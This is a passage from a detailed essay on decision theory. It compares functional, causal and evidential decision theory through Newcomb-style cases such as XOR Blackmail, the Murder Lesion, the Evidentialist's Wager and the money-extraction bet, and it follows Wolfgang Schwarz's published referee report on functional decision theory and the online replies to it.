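She receives the letter. Given that, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays $1,000 rather than expect to lose $1,000,000. An FDT agent reasons that her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites, her options are worth

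```
Pay      −$1,001,000 × t  −  $1,000 × (1 − t)
Refuse   −$1,000,000 × t
```

Paying is $1,000 worse whatever t is. People who would pay get the letter only when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse get it only when they have termites, but both groups have termites equally often. CDT also recommends refusing. Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the homeowner has no craving to notice, so EDT's defenders can't use the tickle defence. As with the transparent boxes, though, the FDT agent lets what she has already seen vary with her decision. A reader who objected to that reasoning in the earlier case may prefer CDT's argument for refusing.

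The last two cases test FDT itself. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she would much rather live with them than die, and she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. The more a CDT agent expects to press, the less she wants to, and she ends up almost certain that she won't. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT's answer depends on how one models psychopathy. They treat it as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways, which depend on the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent then never presses, because if she did she would be a psychopath. On this account, her decision bears on whether she was born a psychopath, although it can't cause this.

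Joyce's Murder Lesion problem causes more trouble. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth -30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot and always hit.

If the assassin ignores her own inclinations, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But wanting to shoot is evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent stops deliberating when her probability of having the lesion is 0.25, since shooting is then worth 0. Levinstein and Soares say she will shoot 25% of the time however strong the correlation is, but that is right only if the correlation is perfect. With the numbers above, the figure should be about 32%. Their objection still holds, because she sometimes shoots even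 when shooting almost guarantees a miss.

Levinstein and Soares reject using the same causal graph for an FDT agent with her algorithm in place of her act, because a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function. An agent who used that graph would do no better. They suppose instead that the lesion affects whether people follow FDT at all. Some people shoot or hold fire automatically, and the lesion makes one of these responses more likely than the other. Everyone else does what FDT recommends. Among those who follow FDT, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so FDT recommends shooting.

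Levinstein and Soares concede that people who shoot may fare worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal theorists say something similar about two-boxers. The defense is stronger here, because in this model people who actually follow FDT gain 2 on average, and the losses fall on those who shoot automatically. But it depends on the particular way Levinstein and Soares fill in the case, and they admit that other ways would call for different answers.

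### What changed on the way to print

"Cheating Death in Damascus" exists as a 2017 draft, a later manuscript anonymized for review, and the version that the *Journal of Philosophy* published in May 2020. Soares is listed first on the draft and Levinstein on the published version. The draft and the manuscript use the same cases and reach the same verdicts, but they differ on how a predictor works.

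In the draft, Death runs a copy or near copy of the traveller's decision procedure, and Levinstein and Soares say that good predictors in general use procedures like those of the people they predict. In the manuscript, this is only one possibility, and Death might instead look her up in an appointment book without knowing anything about how she thinks. They argue that if she considers the book reliable, what is written in it depends on her algorithm. They also added the example of the predictor who goes by eye colour, and a footnote conceding that FDT needs a general theory of when a forecast depends on the agent's algorithm.

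This extends FDT to more predictors, but it also makes subjunctive dependence harder to define. Two copies of a program clearly compute the same function, but an appointment book computes nothing. One could say that whoever filled in the book must have modelled the traveller, but the theory would need a rule for telling when someone has done that.

Some changes address likely objections. In the manuscript, Levinstein and Soares give the XOR Blackmail calculations in full. They also reject the suggestion that CDT gives no verdict in Death in Damascus, arguing that CDT would then not be a general theory of rational action. They may have made these changes for referees, but the texts don't show that.

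The printed abstract has a more modest claim against CDT and EDT than the earlier versions, and is less explicit about FDT's own problems. In the draft and the manuscript, the two older theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the printed abstract has only "counterexamples". It also omits the concession that a full specification of FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Much the same concession appears in the manuscript's conclusion, in stronger terms than in the draft. Unless someone explains how to reason about logical impossibilities, or reformulates FDT to avoid them, the theory "will remain underspecified in important respects".

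Levinstein and Soares argue that these gaps do not affect their cases, because on any acceptable theory two instances of one function would give the same output. This is convincing for exact copies, but less so for a predictor with a decent though imperfect model of the agent, a case they also want to cover. They call the paper a sketch, which they plan to develop in a series. A philosophy journal rejected the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.

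### Greene's test of decision theories by success

Preston Greene spoke at the Cambridge conference in May 2015 and attended MIRI's workshop the following month. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, a chapter in a book that Ahmed edited, he thanks Joyce and two defenders of FDT, Levinstein and Soares, for comments. He cites both FDT papers as manuscripts, so he knew about the theory before its defenders had published it in a journal. The chapter doesn't mention either meeting. The idea he defends is older than MIRI's theory, since David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham had all tried to connect rationality more closely with success.

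Greene argues that EDT's followers can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt to vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise. When both boxes are transparent, they take both boxes, as CDT's followers do, and usually end up poor. Someone with a third theory could then use the taunt against both groups.

Greene wants to test decision theories roughly as a pharmacist tests drugs, using thought experiments in place of trials. The pharmacist varies the treatment, holds everything else constant, and observes the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, varying the act while holding the contents of the boxes constant shows that taking both always yields $1,000 more. Varying the theory instead lets the predictor respond to each kind of agent, and one-boxers then do much better in both the standard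 and the transparent case. Greene concludes that, for causal theorists, the disagreement over the problem is about what to vary, and that they can take one box without giving up causation.

Decision theorists usually hold that what is rational depends on the agent's beliefs, which seems to make such a test impossible. Greene answers by imagining a world in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, so that her probabilities match the objective chances, and working out the average results there. He points out that others already do this without saying so. In Robert Nozick's original story, the agent merely has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, so nothing follows about who gets rich unless that confidence is justified.

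He adds two conditions. The agent must have unlimited ability to think, and rewards must not depend on which theory she uses. If a demon kills everyone who believes in CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets the second condition because the predictor rewards a predicted act. The smoking lesion causes no difficulty either, since neither the smoker's act nor her decision theory affects the lesion. If her theory tells her to abstain, she only loses the pleasure of smoking.

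In Death in Damascus, Greene's test gives the same results as FDT. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so the better theory is the one that sends people to the more pleasant city. If the random coin is for sale, the better theory recommends buying it. If one varies acts instead of theories, the case has no stable result, because the traveller's view of what each act would cause keeps changing as she deliberates. Greene thinks this supports Joyce's view that going to either city is permissible.

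The older success-first theories do less well. Gauthier recommends acting on the plan that would have been best at some earlier time, but doesn't say which time. McClennen's agent keeps the resolutions she has made, which doesn't help if she first hears about the predictor when she sees the boxes. Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen from her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence. To pass the smoking lesion test, she must assess that strategy causally, and the result then depends on whether the prediction has already been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should commit to one-boxing only if the probability that the prediction hasn't been made yet is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone without evidence could assign such a probability.

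He suggests that FDT "might" solve this problem because it doesn't rely on causation or time, but he does not endorse FDT. The two approaches conflict when the prediction is made before the agent is born. Levinstein and Soares say that subjunctive dependence can hold even then, so an FDT agent should still take one box. Greene says that the agent's theory can't have caused such a prediction, and that comparing outcomes would test whatever produced the agent rather than her own rationality. A committed causal theorist can also reject the test from the start. Greene varies theories because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap, but a two-boxer can accept that it sometimes is one.

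### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic person who is unsure which decision theory is right should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is probably right. They include both academic philosophers and AI decision theorists. William MacAskill was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Carl Shulman worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, also in Oxford. Johannes Treutlein had spoken at the Munich meeting in 2018, and Caspar Oesterheld contributed to the special issue that followed. The acknowledgements don't mention a meeting, so the paper's link to these exchanges is that some of its authors took part in them.

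In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and none otherwise.

1. By EDT's calculation, one box saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and two boxes save 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 in favour of one box.
2. By CDT's calculation, two boxes always save one more life than one box.
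3. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT weighs 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 against 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088. She takes both boxes unless something makes EDT's stakes at least 11.25 times larger.
4. Other people may face similar choices and reason in similar ways. For EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, so their patients count. For CDT, they make no difference, because she can't affect what they do.
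5. If her taking one box makes each of these people 1% more likely to do the same, 1,025 of them are enough.

MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be that many. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives. If the universe is infinite, they argue, any credence in EDT above zero may be enough, though they rely on a contested way of comparing infinite worlds.

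The argument depends on hedging between decision theories, which the paper defends with several examples. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, box A is empty and box B may hold $1,000,000. CDT is indifferent between taking both boxes and taking only box B, while EDT strongly favours taking only box B, so someone with 90% confidence in CDT has nothing to lose by following EDT. In another example, ten lives may depend on a decision, and a book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory but costs $5 to read. Each theory taken alone says not to buy the book, since the person deciding could act on that theory without paying, but refusing to spend the $5 seems reckless.

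MacAskill and colleagues respond to the objection that measuring both theories' stakes in lives unfairly favours EDT. They describe an agent whose evil twin makes the same choice with half as much money and gives it to a harmful cause. This lowers the stakes for EDT to $4,800 and leaves them at $10,000 for CDT. So other people's choices can make the stakes lower for EDT than for CDT, though MacAskill and colleagues think this will rarely happen once one considers everyone whose decisions resemble one's own.

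They treat another objection, an infinite regress, as a serious unsolved problem, but assume that it has a solution. Someone unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about how to hedge between them, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. A causal theorist who thinks she should simply follow the theory she finds most plausible can reject the argument at this point.

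The paper also extends the wager to people who are unsure between CDT and FDT, since FDT too can take account of other people's choices without a causal connection. This step is less secure. EDT counts any correlation that the agent's choice is evidence for, however weak. FDT counts only people whose decisions depend on the same function or a similar one, and whether someone who is 1% more likely to choose as she does would qualify depends on the theory of similarity that Levinstein and Soares say is missing. (MacAskill and colleagues also cite a manuscript on FDT by Greene and Levinstein, so these two visitors to MIRI's 2015 workshops later worked together.)

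### A bet against causal decision theorists

CDT's defenders can say that Newcomb's predictor offers two-boxers a worse deal. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) tried to find a case in which a CDT agent could walk away with her money but chooses not to. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, was Oesterheld's doctoral adviser. They thank Treutlein for comments and cite both *Cheating Death in Damascus* and Greene's chapter, but mention no meeting. Stuart Armstrong, who spoke at the 2015 conference, had independently posted an almost identical case online, so one can't trace the idea to a single conversation.

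A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Any box he buys has a 25% chance of containing money, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. Neither an EDT agent nor an FDT agent would buy a box.

Let p0, p1 and p2 be a CDT agent's probabilities that the seller predicted he would take no box, box 1 and box 2. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so the chance of being full is p0 + p2 for box 1 and p0 + p1 for box 2. The two chances add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is one half or more. A box with that chance is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys one for $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

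In *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a LessWrong reader objected that a buyer who expects to find $0.75 in the box won't pay $1 for it. Oesterheld answered that $0.75 is the expected amount given that the buyer buys the box. EDT uses that figure, while CDT uses the buyer's estimate before he takes his own choice into account.

The loss becomes certain if the seller makes another offer a day earlier. On Monday, after she has made her prediction, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid seeing the boxes on Tuesday. The CDT agent knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, even though he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

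Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies. A causal theorist might insist that a rational buyer is unpredictable, but if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Even if she can guess the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, she can profit by putting a little over $2 in a box instead of $3. The buyer might toss a coin, but then she could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one.

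Other replies modify CDT. If the buyer chooses a policy on Monday for both days, he avoids the certain loss, but the single offer on Tuesday still costs him $0.25 on average. If he instead uses a range of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them, he buys nothing and can still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. The bet therefore counts against standard CDT, but not against every theory that allows two-boxing.

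In a blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that they have refuted a version of CDT he doesn't hold. Their buyer uses the probabilities he had before deliberating, but Schwarz thinks an act must have the highest expected utility at the time the agent chooses it. By that standard, the buyer can't rationally take either box, because once he decides on one, the other looks better. He can't rationally leave both either, because if he expects to do that, he should expect to find money in them. So he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how that indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

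The case is harder if the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, because then no choice is stable and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz says that leaving both boxes still seems better than buying one, but he could also understand someone who held that no option is permitted or forbidden. In that case, a buyer who knows he is inclined to do something foolish on Tuesday might reasonably pay to prevent it. In a related post, Schwarz writes that he isn't sure what to say about such decision problems. He avoids recommending the losing bet, but he leaves CDT with no answer, or an unfinished one, where Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted an answer. Levinstein and Soares did not accept the lack of an answer in Death in Damascus, though their own theory is unfinished in other places.

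Schwarz was more worried by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she will end up with, $100 in the box after it, and −$100 in the box before it. Because the predictor is reliable, she can expect the next box to contain $100 more than hers, so CDT tells her to swap. If the predictor was right, she gets nothing from her new box and has paid $60, while an EDT agent keeps her first box and breaks even. Schwarz defends the swap by comparing the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the first box differently for the two agents, and the CDT agent makes the best of what she has.

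## Wolfgang Schwarz's published referee report and the replies

Schwarz had criticised FDT some years before he wrote about Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet. A philosophy journal asked him to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper "Functional Decision Theory", and in December 2018 he published much of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had advised the editors to allow resubmission after major revisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it, which Schwarz found understandable. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the two were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory was having trouble gaining ground among philosophers. Academic decision theorists had said little about the theory in public, as William MacAskill noted the following year in *A Critique of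 Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz thinks that FDT is wrong and that the paper fell short of the standard for publication. He says that published papers rarely convince him, so his disagreement was no reason to reject this one. He expects a paper to make a significant point, explain it clearly, place itself correctly in the literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper did only the first of these. He also thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. He denied that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders. The top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of the papers they receive.

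This is one referee's account. Schwarz lightly edited his complaints and left some out, and his post doesn't include the views of the editors or any other referee.

### Blackmail

In Schwarz's first case, a blackmailer has found out about an indiscretion that would ruin her victim, and she wants $1 to keep quiet. She is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting how people will react. The victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been threatened.

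Suppose that ruin costs 1,000 and paying costs 1. The blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, and she predicts correctly with probability r. Before anyone has received a threat, the expected losses are

```
Refuse   (1 − r) × 1,000
Pay      r × 1
```

If r is 0.99, people who refuse lose 10 on average and people who pay lose 0.99, so FDT recommends paying. If r is 0.9999, people who refuse lose 0.1 on average and people who pay lose about 1, so FDT recommends refusing. The average losses are equal when r is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Once the threat has arrived, an agent loses 1 by paying and 1,000 by refusing, whatever r is, and a CDT agent considers only those two losses.

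Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case in their paper, with a ruin of $1,000,000 and a demand for $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, an FDT agent refuses, because refusing costs $900 on average. (They add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. They must mean 0.11%, since an error rate of 0.011% makes refusing cheaper still.)

Schwarz's example therefore works only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. A commenter called James pointed this out in October 2022 and called the mistake "very concerning". Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the $1 if the blackmailer is fallible enough, but answered that FDT would still refuse some highly reliable blackmailer and that his argument requires only this. In the passage James quoted from the post, Schwarz wrote only that the blackmailer is not infallible. The post now also describes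 her as extremely reliable, so Schwarz probably added those words in response.

Other readers objected that an FDT agent could never be in this situation. In the LessWrong thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, from January 2019, one argued that it doesn't matter if a theory fails in cases that can't occur. This reader did not comment on Schwarz's blog, thinking it improper to lobby a judge. Another replied that a blackmailer might simply be bad at predicting people. Yudkowsky and Soares first assume a perfect predictor, but they say the agent should also refuse an imperfect one, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the prediction was wrong. So their theory allows for people who refuse and are ruined. The first reader conceded that the case could be set up in different ways, and said that an FDT agent would pay if the threat didn't depend on its policy.

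A more promising argument is that such cases are rare. A commenter called artifax made it under the post, also in January 2019, arguing that if predictors are merely good, the situations in which CDT does better are less likely than those in which FDT does better, so FDT does better on average. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he denied that this average shows which theory is right. He preferred to compare the theories' results over a wide range of decision problems, however each problem came about. By that test CDT agents generally do better, though he admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

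His test does assume much of what the two sides dispute. Taking the threat as given leaves out a benefit that FDT counts in favor of refusing. A population average includes that benefit, which a causal theorist thinks has no bearing on the choice. So both sides can accept the calculation above and still disagree about whether someone who has received a threat should act on that calculation.

### Procreation

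Schwarz's other case is meant to be worse for FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that his father wouldn't have had any. So FDT recommends having children. CDT and EDT recommend against it, because they treat his existence as given.

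For example, suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life 90, and not existing 0, and there is a 20% chance that his father's choice depended on the same output of FDT as his own. Then having children is worth 90 and not having them is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and has a life worth 100.

A disposition to refuse blackmail can at least protect the person who has it. But the son's disposition played no part in his birth, because his father decided to have a child before the son had any dispositions. Greene has a similar doubt about predictions made before an agent is born. Schwarz concludes that FDT doesn't even amount to asking which disposition would be best for the agent to have.

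In January 2022 a commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, because remaining childless leads to a good life for the CDT agent and to no life for the FDT agent. One could instead give each agent a father who followed the agent's own theory. CDT fathers would then have no children, so there would be no CDT sons to do better. This is a reasonable reply if the question is which theory a whole family should follow. But the son can't choose his father's theory, and in Schwarz's case a CDT agent does well because his father followed FDT.

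James thought the story was impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his existence must have depended on his own father's choice, and so on back through the generations. Artifax had traced this back to an ancestor at the start who had no such reason to have children and so wouldn't have had any. Schwarz replied that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and may be wrong. Schwarz was willing to be corrected, but he wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case.

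In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent supposes a different output for one particular input, its own beliefs and observations. A father and son have different beliefs and observations, so strictly speaking, supposing a different output for the son implies nothing about the father's. If FDT's defenders say this, they avoid the problem in Procreation, but the theory then barely applies to people who reason in similar but not identical ways, and they want it to cover those people too. They would need a rule for how similar two decisions must be, which Levinstein and Soares also admit is missing.

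### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz agrees that cases with the structure of Blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma have probably come up often in human evolution. But he thinks one can get the same behaviour by giving a CDT agent different goals. In his version of the dilemma, two clones get one year in prison each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one clone cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, and so wants the lowest total. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent with these goals has a reason to stay silent. Similarly, a proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer has a reason to refuse. Such agents would still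 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says situations like it practically never arise.

Schwarz called FDT's advice "insane" in the twin case, Blackmail and the transparent-box problem. Later, on LessWrong, he took this back for the twin case, which he called tricky, though he still thought CDT gave the right advice.

James objected that changing an agent's goals doesn't fix how it chooses. He compared thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. One would write the decision theory as a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and score the strategy. It wouldn't matter if the problem was far-fetched, because a correct program should pass every test. James claimed that FDT passes them all and its rivals don't. Schwarz answered that FDT, unlike CDT and EDT, is "still only a sketch", and that somebody has to decide what counts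 as passing. In his view FDT fails every test in his post. He added that the hubris of FDT's defenders was another reason academic philosophers had not taken it up, and gave James's comment as an example.

### What follows from an impossible supposition

Several of the complaints in the report concern what an FDT agent is supposed to imagine. Much of the paper reads to Schwarz as though the agent should ask what would happen if it took one box. But many causal theorists define CDT by that very question, so FDT would just be CDT with unusual answers. Suppose that both boxes are transparent and box B is empty. By the ordinary rules of English, someone who took only box B would get an empty box, and Schwarz sees no argument in the paper for the claim that she would get a million. (This example fits his version of the problem better than theirs, in which an FDT agent who finds box B empty takes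 both boxes.)

Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares drop these claims and say that the agent should suppose that FDT outputs a given act, rather than suppose that the agent does it. They could accept this with little change, since their formula already intervenes on the function's output.

It still leaves them with logical counterfactuals, though. Schwarz points out that mathematicians also suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then everything would be true if FDT recommended two-boxing. Box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The five-and-ten problem shows how a program can go wrong by relying on such statements. Barnett's thesis from the same year raises the same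 objection.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their agent doesn't use proofs to work out what follows. It changes only what lies along the arrows of its graph, so the rest of arithmetic stays as it was. In their examples this avoids the problem, because they draw the arrows themselves. They have no general method for finding the arrows, which they say is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

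They also compare their agent to mathematicians, who reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison doesn't help much, because a mathematician exploring an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, whereas an FDT agent may have to suppose something it already knows to be false. A later blog post, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, proposes a way around Schwarz's objection, but its author thinks it probably won't work.

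Schwarz's next complaint is about the probabilities that result. After supposing that the function returns "two boxes", the agent is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms imply that the function returns "one box". The agent would be certain of the axioms and also certain that something they imply is false, which ordinary probability theory forbids. FDT's defenders could reply that no real reasoner is certain of everything that its beliefs imply, so decision theory needs a looser kind of probability anyway. (MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is a partial answer along these lines.)

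This reply makes it harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to rely on Joyce, whose representation theorem they say applies to FDT. A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Such theorems matter to academic decision theorists because they support a theory without appealing to intuitions about particular cases. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that FDT can supply its own suppositions because Joyce left open which ones an agent should use. Schwarz answers that Joyce required suppositions to leave the probabilities coherent, and required that supposing an act make it certain that the agent does it. FDT's suppositions fail the second requirement in Blackmail, because if FDT recommends refusing, there will probably be no threat to refuse.

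The authors could meet the second requirement by evaluating policies instead of acts, as they prefer to do anyway. An agent can have the policy of refusing threats even if nobody threatens her. But that wouldn't make the probabilities coherent, so they would still need a new proof.

Schwarz also asks how much else changes under the supposition. If FDT recommends one act in one problem and another act in a second, does the second output stay the same when the agent supposes a different output for the first? If it doesn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want both answers. When their agent sees two full boxes, she holds fixed what she would do on seeing box B empty. But when she decides whether to go to the gym, she assumes that next week's choice will match this week's if there are no relevant differences.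 Each assumption is plausible in its own case, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for telling such cases apart.

Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't suppose something possible instead, such as being the kind of agent who takes one box. The paper considers a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. It objects that the predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so one would still have to imagine a different forecast. This objection isn't convincing for an ordinary predictor, who would have noticed if the agent had been different. A better objection is that under Schwarz's suggestion, as under Barnett's policy-based theory, twins with no common history would no longer cooperate.

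### Fair problems and Newcomb's Revenge

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If the outcome depends on everything her act is evidence for, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can find only one reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, and he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

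The authors would repeat that Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice and not a way of thinking. But they admit that they can't define fairness formally, and they describe a problem case in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, although the punishment depends only on acts. The authors think this is unfair to her, and that her result should be compared with that of a CDT agent who plays against a copy of himself. They don't know how to convert games this way in general.

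Schwarz later gave a sharper example, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes are the same, but the demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. People who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would take two leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz doesn't see why this is any less fair than the original, since each demon rewards people with a particular disposition. No one can say which of the two problems they are more likely to face without knowing more about the world.

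Yudkowsky and Soares had already described almost the same case in their paper and set it aside because it punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. Newcomb's predictor forecasts the choice the agent is about to make, whereas the demon in Newcomb's Revenge forecasts one she may never face. This difference is real, but it matters less to a causal theorist, who thinks that in both cases the predictor has finished acting before the agent chooses.

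In April 2023 a reader argued that Newcomb-like problems are much more common than the revenge kind, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, and hardly anyone rewards the untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that the argument may depend on an oversimplified picture of what people want. Real people care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so they can have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

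In the same post, he accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational agent who learned of the setup before the prediction would bind herself to take one box. She would later take one box without deciding to, because she would just be carrying out her earlier plan. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that defenders of FDT could accept much the same description. They would present their theory as an account of which commitments to make and keep, and academic decision theory would cover which choices are rational. This would remove some of the disagreement, but the two sides would still disagree about which commitments to make, because Schwarz uses Newcomb's Revenge to argue that it may not pay to commit oneself to one-boxing before knowing which demon is coming.

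### Precedents and rival theories

Schwarz complained that the paper mentioned neither David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, though both closely resemble FDT and respond to similar cases. One paragraph could have fixed this. The online version cites a 1994 article by Gauthier, but not his book or anything by Fisher.

Schwarz also found Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. They say, for example, that an EDT agent who is certain she will take $1 rather than $100 must take the $1. Schwarz guesses that they assume the value of taking the $100 is undefined, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. Many people deny the first assumption, and he doesn't know why anyone would accept the second. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that their formula for EDT leaves out acts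 with probability zero, but defenders of EDT don't have to accept that formula.

Another charge was that CDT also asks agents to imagine something impossible, a change in their act without a change in their decision function. Schwarz replies that when he considers taking one box, he imagines that his decision function outputs one-boxing, and only the contents of the boxes stay the same. This is a good answer for a person, who could have reasoned differently. If the agent is a deterministic program, however, imagining a different act means imagining either a different program or a different output from the same program. A different output from the same program is a logical counterfactual, so CDT may have part of the same problem.

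### The hypothetical victim

The best-known reply on LessWrong came from a user called dxu in January 2019. Dxu thought Schwarz had assumed that once you are in a situation, it doesn't matter how you got there, and that this assumption was so natural he hadn't noticed it. As a counterexample, dxu described a predictor who pays you $500 if he forecasts that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The game never takes place, but whether you get the money depends on how it would have gone. One could also tell the story from the point of view of the imagined player, who suddenly finds himself in a white void across the board from Kasparov, unaware that he is hypothetical.

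Dxu argued that one can read Blackmail in the same way. The person facing the threat might be the real victim or the hypothetical one whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. If he pays, he is almost certainly real. If he refuses, he is very likely hypothetical, and his refusal keeps the real person from receiving a threat, so he should refuse.

Another reader wondered whether this required the blackmailer to create a conscious simulation of the victim, and thought that unlikely. Someone might predict that a man will pay just from seeing that he looks nervous. If there were simulations, CDT could also recommend refusing, because a simulated victim's refusal would cause the real victim to escape the threat. Consider the figures used above, for a CDT agent who cares only about the real person and expects him to pay if threatened. Refusing leaves the real person 1 better off if the agent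 is the simulation and 999 worse off if the agent is real, so the agent would refuse if he were more than 99.9% sure that he was the simulation.

The reader then noticed that dxu had explicitly allowed for predictions made without any simulation. In that case, the victim would have to be unsure whether he exists at all, which the reader found hard to make sense of. Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't argued for this in their paper, so it seemed premature to the reader to blame philosophers' resistance on an inability to question their assumptions.

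A visitor raised dxu's argument in the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* in May 2020. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. He agreed that he was making the assumption dxu had identified, but he considered it plausible and said neither the paper nor dxu had given him a reason to drop it. Dxu's retelling makes FDT's reasoning easier to follow, but it doesn't help the person Schwarz had asked about, the real victim of a blackmailer's mistake, who will be ruined if he refuses.

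### Fred's wages and three autopilots

A reader signing as D, who was also sceptical of FDT, wrote some of the later comments. In D's example, as Schwarz reconstructs it, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had worked out that, under FDT, he should return the $9, and that otherwise she would have given him $10. Fred can keep the $20, and Alice can't do anything about it. But an FDT agent returns the $9, because it compares ending up with $11 if it returns the money with ending up with $10 if it doesn't. The example has the same structure as the transparent-box problem, without the million dollars. D suspected that people favour one-boxing because the prize is large and taking both boxes looks greedy. Yudkowsky and Soares had attributed the opposite intuition to framing.

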